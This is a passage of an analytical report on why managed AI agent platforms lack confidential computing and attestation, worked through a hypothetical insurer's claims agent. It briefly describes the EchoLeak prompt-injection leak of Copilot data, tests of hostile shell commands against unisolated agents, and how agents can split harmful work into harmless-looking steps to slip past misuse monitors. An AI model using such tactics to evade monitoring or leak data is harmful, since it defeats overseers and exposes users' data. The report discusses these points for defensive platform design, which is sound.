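| Claude Managed Agents | One gVisor container per session | Anthropic | Eligible organisations, for certain data | The documentation does not offer it |
| OpenAI Agents API | One workspace per session | OpenAI | Yes, for API content | The documentation does not offer it |

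### AgentCore on the customer's own instances

In August 2026 AWS added a second way to run agents on AgentCore, called Instances. It looks more promising for attestation because the agent runs on an EC2 machine in the customer's own account, and ordinary EC2 machines can host enclaves or produce attestation documents.

However, AWS still operates the machine. AWS's *Instances* explains that AgentCore launches, patches and terminates these machines and that customers have restricted permissions on them. To use a Nitro Enclave, the insurer would have to enable enclaves when the parent instance starts. To attest the whole instance, it would have to supply a machine image it had built and measured. AWS's documented launch settings include the operating system, the hardware requirements and a key for remote login, but no field for enclaves or a custom image.

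Even if the insurer could get an attestation document from such a machine, it wouldn't know which measurements to expect, because AWS supplies the image and may use a newer one when a stopped session resumes. AWS says the configuration format requires a launch template source. An insurer that needs attestation should ask AWS whether this setting accepts a template with enclaves enabled. The documentation describes no other way to get attestation.

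Instances also has weaker isolation inside the machine. Several agents can share one instance, and according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, neither containers nor processes form a security boundary between them. If the insurer put a hospital's agent on the same instance as its claims agent, the hospital's agent might be able to read the payment credential, even if the instance had passed attestation.

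### What customer-held keys protect

All five providers let at least some customers hold an encryption key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, for example, describes a key that the customer creates in its own cloud account and Anthropic uses to encrypt certain stored data. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the cloud provider's audit log records each use. OpenAI has a similar scheme, in which the customer's master key protects the data keys that OpenAI generates.

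These keys protect stored data. When the claims agent needs a note about an earlier claim, the platform uses the insurer's key service to decrypt it, as the insurer has authorised it to do. The note is then in the platform's memory as plain text. The insurer can see that someone used the key, and can cut off future access by revoking it. On Google's platform, disabling the key also prevents sandboxes from starting or resuming, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) for sandboxes*.

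Customer keys also don't cover everything in storage. In a Google sandbox, they protect the disk and the snapshots, which can include a copy of the memory, but they don't protect environment variables. If an insurer passed its payment credential to the agent in an environment variable, the insurer's key would not protect that credential.

Managed agent platforms lack an attestation check before key release. With a Nitro Enclave, AWS's key service checks the enclave's measurements before it releases a key. A managed platform could support the same check if its machines produced attestation documents, and customers could keep their existing key services.

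### Other customers come first in the threat model

AWS describes AgentCore's isolation as a barrier against other customers' workloads, and Microsoft describes sessions as isolated from one another. Neither description covers access by the company running the platform. AWS says its staff can't read memory on Nitro hosts, so it may see little to gain from a confidential default, though it hasn't given this as the reason. Google and Microsoft would find that reason harder to defend, because they sell confidential virtual machines to customers who don't want to trust the host.

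The providers have good reason to worry about other threats first. AgentCore doesn't check whether a session identifier belongs to the user who sends it. If the insurer's web application uses one AWS identity for all claimants and accepts session identifiers from their browsers, one claimant could enter another's identifier and reach that person's session. AWS leaves it to the customer to prevent this. A TEE wouldn't help, because the request arrives through the service's normal interface.

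Forough and colleagues also cite the EchoLeak attack of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. In tests they cite of agents that ran without isolation, more than 75% of hostile shell commands succeeded. Unlike memory encryption, sandboxes limit the damage from such commands, which explains why the platforms built sandboxes first. It doesn't explain why the platforms still have no attestation, since a provider can run a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine.

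### Speed is a weak reason

Most of the machines that run managed agents don't need a confidential GPU, because the model runs elsewhere. AgentCore's microVMs have no GPU at all. OpenAI's largest hosted sandbox has four virtual CPUs and 16 gigabytes of memory, and Microsoft's largest had two virtual CPUs and 4 gibibytes in April 2026. Making the agent's own machine confidential by default would therefore require only SEV-SNP or TDX, and SEV-SNP slows ordinary software only slightly.

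The model does need a GPU, and its overhead depends on how busy the GPU is. In tests by Cai and colleagues, throughput fell by 15% with a single request but by less than 3% with 64 at once, plausibly because encrypting each transfer between CPU and GPU adds a fixed overhead that simultaneous requests share. If those figures held across a fleet of 100 GPUs, the provider would need about 18 more to make up for a 15% loss, but only about three for a 3% loss. A large provider can usually keep its GPUs busy, so its loss would be closer to the lower figure.

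The first word of a reply arrived about 11 milliseconds later in Omega than in an ordinary container. Nobody would notice this delay in a single reply, but an agent that makes 200 model calls in a row would take about two seconds longer.

These results come from a small model on one GPU. A frontier model needs many GPUs, and the traffic between them needs protection too. Forough and colleagues still list the performance of confidential GPUs at the scale of large language models as an open problem. But Apple already sends complex requests to confidential Blackwell GPUs at Google, so the overhead is acceptable for at least one very large service.

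### Price, hardware and density

Confidential GPUs are hard to get. Google offers its confidential H100 machines in only three zones and doesn't let customers reserve them. On AWS, most of the GPU families that AgentCore Instances supports use chips with no confidential mode. A provider that wanted every model call to be confidential would have to replace many working GPUs. This is a good reason not to make model calls confidential by default, but it doesn't apply to the agent's own machine.

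The agent's main expense is a dedicated machine. AgentCore charges for microVMs by the processor time and memory they use, while an instance costs the same whether it's busy or idle. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* reports an analysis by eCorpIT that found the two cost the same when the processor is about 24% busy. The claims agent spends most of its time waiting for the model and for hospitals. If it kept its processor 5% busy, an instance would cost up to 4.8 times as much as a microVM (24 divided by 5). The real ratio would be lower because AgentCore also charges for the microVM's memory.

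These prices are for ordinary machines, but they matter because a customer who wants attestation today usually has to rent a whole instance. A provider that offered confidential microVMs could share machines among customers and avoid most of this cost.

Small sandboxes would make it harder for a provider to share servers efficiently, because AMD's hardware supports only about 500 confidential virtual machines per host. Microsoft's smallest sandbox has half a gibibyte of memory, so a server with 1,024 gibibytes has room for about 2,000. If each were a confidential virtual machine, the server would reach AMD's limit with about three quarters of its memory unused. OpenAI's default sandbox has 4 gigabytes, so the same server would run out of memory at about 250 sandboxes, before reaching the limit.

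Start-up time is a more serious obstacle. Confidential virtual machines took about 18 seconds to boot in tests of Omega. Microsoft's platform removes a session's machine after 15 idle minutes and starts a new one at the next request. If the claims agent received a claim every 20 minutes, it would need a new machine each time, and each machine would also have to pass attestation before receiving the payment credential.

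A provider can hide the delay by starting machines in advance, and OpenAI lets customers do this with sandboxes. An idle confidential machine still takes up memory that another customer could use. Running many agents in one confidential virtual machine, as Omega does, reduces both the delay and the idle memory, but the provider then needs other mechanisms to keep customers apart.

### Updates and debugging

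Managed platforms are attractive partly because the provider installs security patches, as AWS does for the kernel on AgentCore. With attestation, the claims agent could lose its payment credential after an overnight patch, because the insurer's key server wouldn't yet accept the new measurement.

The provider could avoid this by publishing the new reference value before it installs the patch. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, whose devices accept only software listed in a public log. But Apple controls both the servers and the devices that check them, while AWS would have to coordinate with thousands of customers, each with its own policy. Customers could accept anything the provider signs, as with signed enclave images, but they would be trusting the provider to choose the software. A log would at least let them see afterwards what it chose.

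Microsoft says each version of a hosted agent is already a fixed snapshot of the container image, its resources and its environment variables. This is a good starting point for a list of reference values, but the customer currently has only Microsoft's word that the version on the list is the one running.

Debugging is harder to reconcile with confidentiality. AgentCore has a command that opens an interactive shell in a running session, with access to the agent's files and any credentials there. Developers need tools like this when an agent gets stuck mid-task. But if the insurer's employee can open a shell and read the medical files, a valid measurement does little to show who has seen them. A confidential mode would have to remove the shell or record in the attestation evidence whether it was enabled.

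Managed platforms also store a lot of session data to support their features. Anthropic logs every call and result, which lets a developer reconstruct a whole run. OpenAI's harness summarises earlier work when the model's context fills up, and resumes sessions where they left off. Both harnesses have to read this content, so encrypting the sandbox's memory wouldn't hide it from the provider. The harness would have to run in a TEE too, and the stored sessions would need keys that only the approved harness could obtain.

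### Monitoring for misuse

Providers have said most about the need to detect misuse. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses, and calls them necessary to enforce its policies. Some customers qualify for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's existing safety checks for these customers look at each interaction separately, but OpenAI argued in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

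An agent makes this problem worse because it can split a harmful project into many harmless-looking steps. One request might ask for a list of the software on a server, the next for known flaws in that software, and a third for a program that tests one of them. A system administrator could send the same requests as an attacker.

Anthropic requires business customers who want to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Anthropic then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

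This conflicts with privacy, but attestation could help resolve the conflict. The provider could run the monitoring software in a TEE, where it would read prompts from many sessions and report only its verdict. OpenAI is moving in this direction with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. The system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that OpenAI planned a technical white paper for September. An insurer reading the white paper should check whether customers can verify the system's attestation evidence themselves, because otherwise they still depend on OpenAI's promise.

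Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. He also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. If the monitor suspends the claims agent by mistake, for example, somebody has to look at what the agent did to decide the appeal, which is impossible if the system hides the content from everyone.

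Another weakness of attested monitoring is that customers can trust the monitor only if someone they trust has read its code, but if the code is public, people planning misuse can read it too. The provider could instead show the code to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, as Meta does with its system prompts, but most customers would then be relying on the auditors.

Another option for large companies is Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic runs the detection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customer-owned storage, customer keys and fully automated review are each optional, and Anthropic planned broad availability for autumn 2026. This gives customers more control over stored data, but Anthropic's software still has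 to read the logs to detect anything.

### Secret models and outside services

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, and Google doesn't publish Gemini's. An attested hash could therefore show customers only whether the model had changed. Attestation would still be of some use to them, because they could check the software around the model, as iPhones do with Apple's secret models. The provider might also benefit, because its weights would be harder to steal.

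A confidential agent also sends data to services outside its TEE. Some belong to other companies, such as the hospital's records server, and the platform has little control over them. Others belong to the platform itself, such as AgentCore's gateway. When the claims agent calls a tool through the gateway, the gateway reformats the request, calls the tool and returns the result, so it handles the request in plaintext. AWS also says it doesn't encrypt the gateway's logs by default.

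A provider that protected only the microVM would still leave medical data exposed in its own gateway. To justify calling the platform confidential, it would also have to protect the gateway, memory store, credential vault and harness, and give customers evidence that each is protected. This extra work is probably a bigger obstacle than processor speed. AWS can encrypt a microVM's memory without changing how customers use it, but it would need to redesign several services so that its own software couldn't read the content they handle.

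### Do customers want it?

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries by the market research firm IDC, in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were testing or piloting it. The figures cover confidential computing in general, so a company that protects one database counts as much as one that protects all its agents. Forough and colleagues don't discuss who paid for the survey. Sellers of a technology often pay for research into demand for it, so an insurer should find out who funded this survey before relying on the 75%.

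The features the platforms have built may be better evidence. When AWS launched Instances, it promoted sessions of up to 14 days, GPUs and shared file systems for teams of agents. Sharing a machine among agents is close to the opposite of isolating them. A Wells Fargo executive praised Anthropic's new safeguards because they let the bank keep custody of its data. Large customers evidently ask for control over storage and keys. They may privately ask for attestation, but attestation hasn't become a standard feature.

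Demand can also be weak because supply is weak. Customers who can't buy an attested agent platform can't show providers that they would pay for one, and many customers have never heard of attestation.

### How the default could change

Providers could start by encrypting the memory of the agent's machine by default, without giving customers evidence that the encryption is on. Most agents wouldn't need to change, because confidential virtual machines run existing software. Google is well placed to do this because its agent sandboxes already run on GKE nodes, which have a confidential version. Encryption of stored data became a default in the same way, and AgentCore now does it without any setup. Encrypting memory would protect against an intruder in the hypervisor, but customers would have to trust that the provider had turned it on.

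Attestation could follow as an option. Customers who didn't want to check the evidence themselves could leave it to a library, much as an iPhone checks Apple's servers without involving its owner. Regulation might speed this up, but it isn't yet clear how an insurer could use attestation evidence to comply with the EU's AI Act or with DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance. Forough and colleagues list alignment with both laws among the open problems.

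Even if full confidentiality were cheap, the case for offering it as an option would be much stronger than the case for making it the default. An agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need it, and its developers would lose some of their debugging tools. Customers might also wrongly assume that a platform labelled "confidential" protects them from prompt injection. The most likely outcome is probably that platforms will encrypt memory for everyone and provide attestation to customers who ask for it.

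### What a customer can do now

An insurer that needs attestation today can run the claims agent in its own attested environment and call a hosted model over the internet. The arrangement works like this:

1. The insurer puts the control code and the payment checks in an attested environment, such as a Nitro Enclave or Google's Confidential Space.
2. Its key server releases the payment credential and the key for the model's API only after attestation.
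3. When a claim arrives, the control code replaces names, addresses and policy numbers with placeholders. It keeps the list of replacements inside the TEE.
4. It opens a TLS connection from inside the TEE to the model provider and sends the prompt.
5. It restores the names in the reply, then checks any proposed payment with ordinary code.

This protects the credential from the cloud operator. The model provider never receives the credential, but it still reads every prompt as plain text. Even with placeholders, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date may be enough to identify a patient. ZDR limits only what the provider stores, so its machines can still read prompts while the model is running. The provider could also return altered replies, so the payment checks have to treat every reply as untrusted.

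Anthropic and OpenAI offer a seemingly easier route, in which the insurer keeps the managed harness but runs the tools in its own sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes this as keeping execution within the customer's boundaries. The insurer could run the sandbox in a confidential virtual machine and use attestation to release the service key that connects it to Anthropic. The insurer would have to do all the checking itself, because Anthropic's *Security model* states that Anthropic doesn't verify the sandbox's image and couldn't detect a compromise there.

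This route exposes more than the first. The harness still receives the prompts and the tool results it needs, and Anthropic still hosts the agent's long-term memory. Zero data retention (ZDR) isn't available either. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes Managed Agents from ZDR because session transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's Agents API doesn't support ZDR even with a self-hosted sandbox, and it offers data residency only in the United States, which may rule it out for a European insurer.

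| Arrangement | Where the payment credential can stay | Who outside the insurer can read the medical files |
|---|---|---|
| Managed agent in the provider's sandbox | The platform's credential vault | The platform and the model provider |
| Managed agent with the insurer's own attested sandbox | The insurer's TEE | The provider of the harness and model, for anything the tools return |
| The insurer's own attested agent with a hosted model | The insurer's TEE | The model provider, for anything in a prompt |
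| The insurer's own attested agent with an open-weight model on a confidential GPU | The insurer's TEE | Nobody, apart from the tools that receive them |

The last arrangement gives the most privacy, but the insurer has to find a confidential GPU and accept a model that may be some months behind the best. The insurer could also send the medical files only to its own model and use the hosted one for questions without personal data, such as how to interpret a policy clause.
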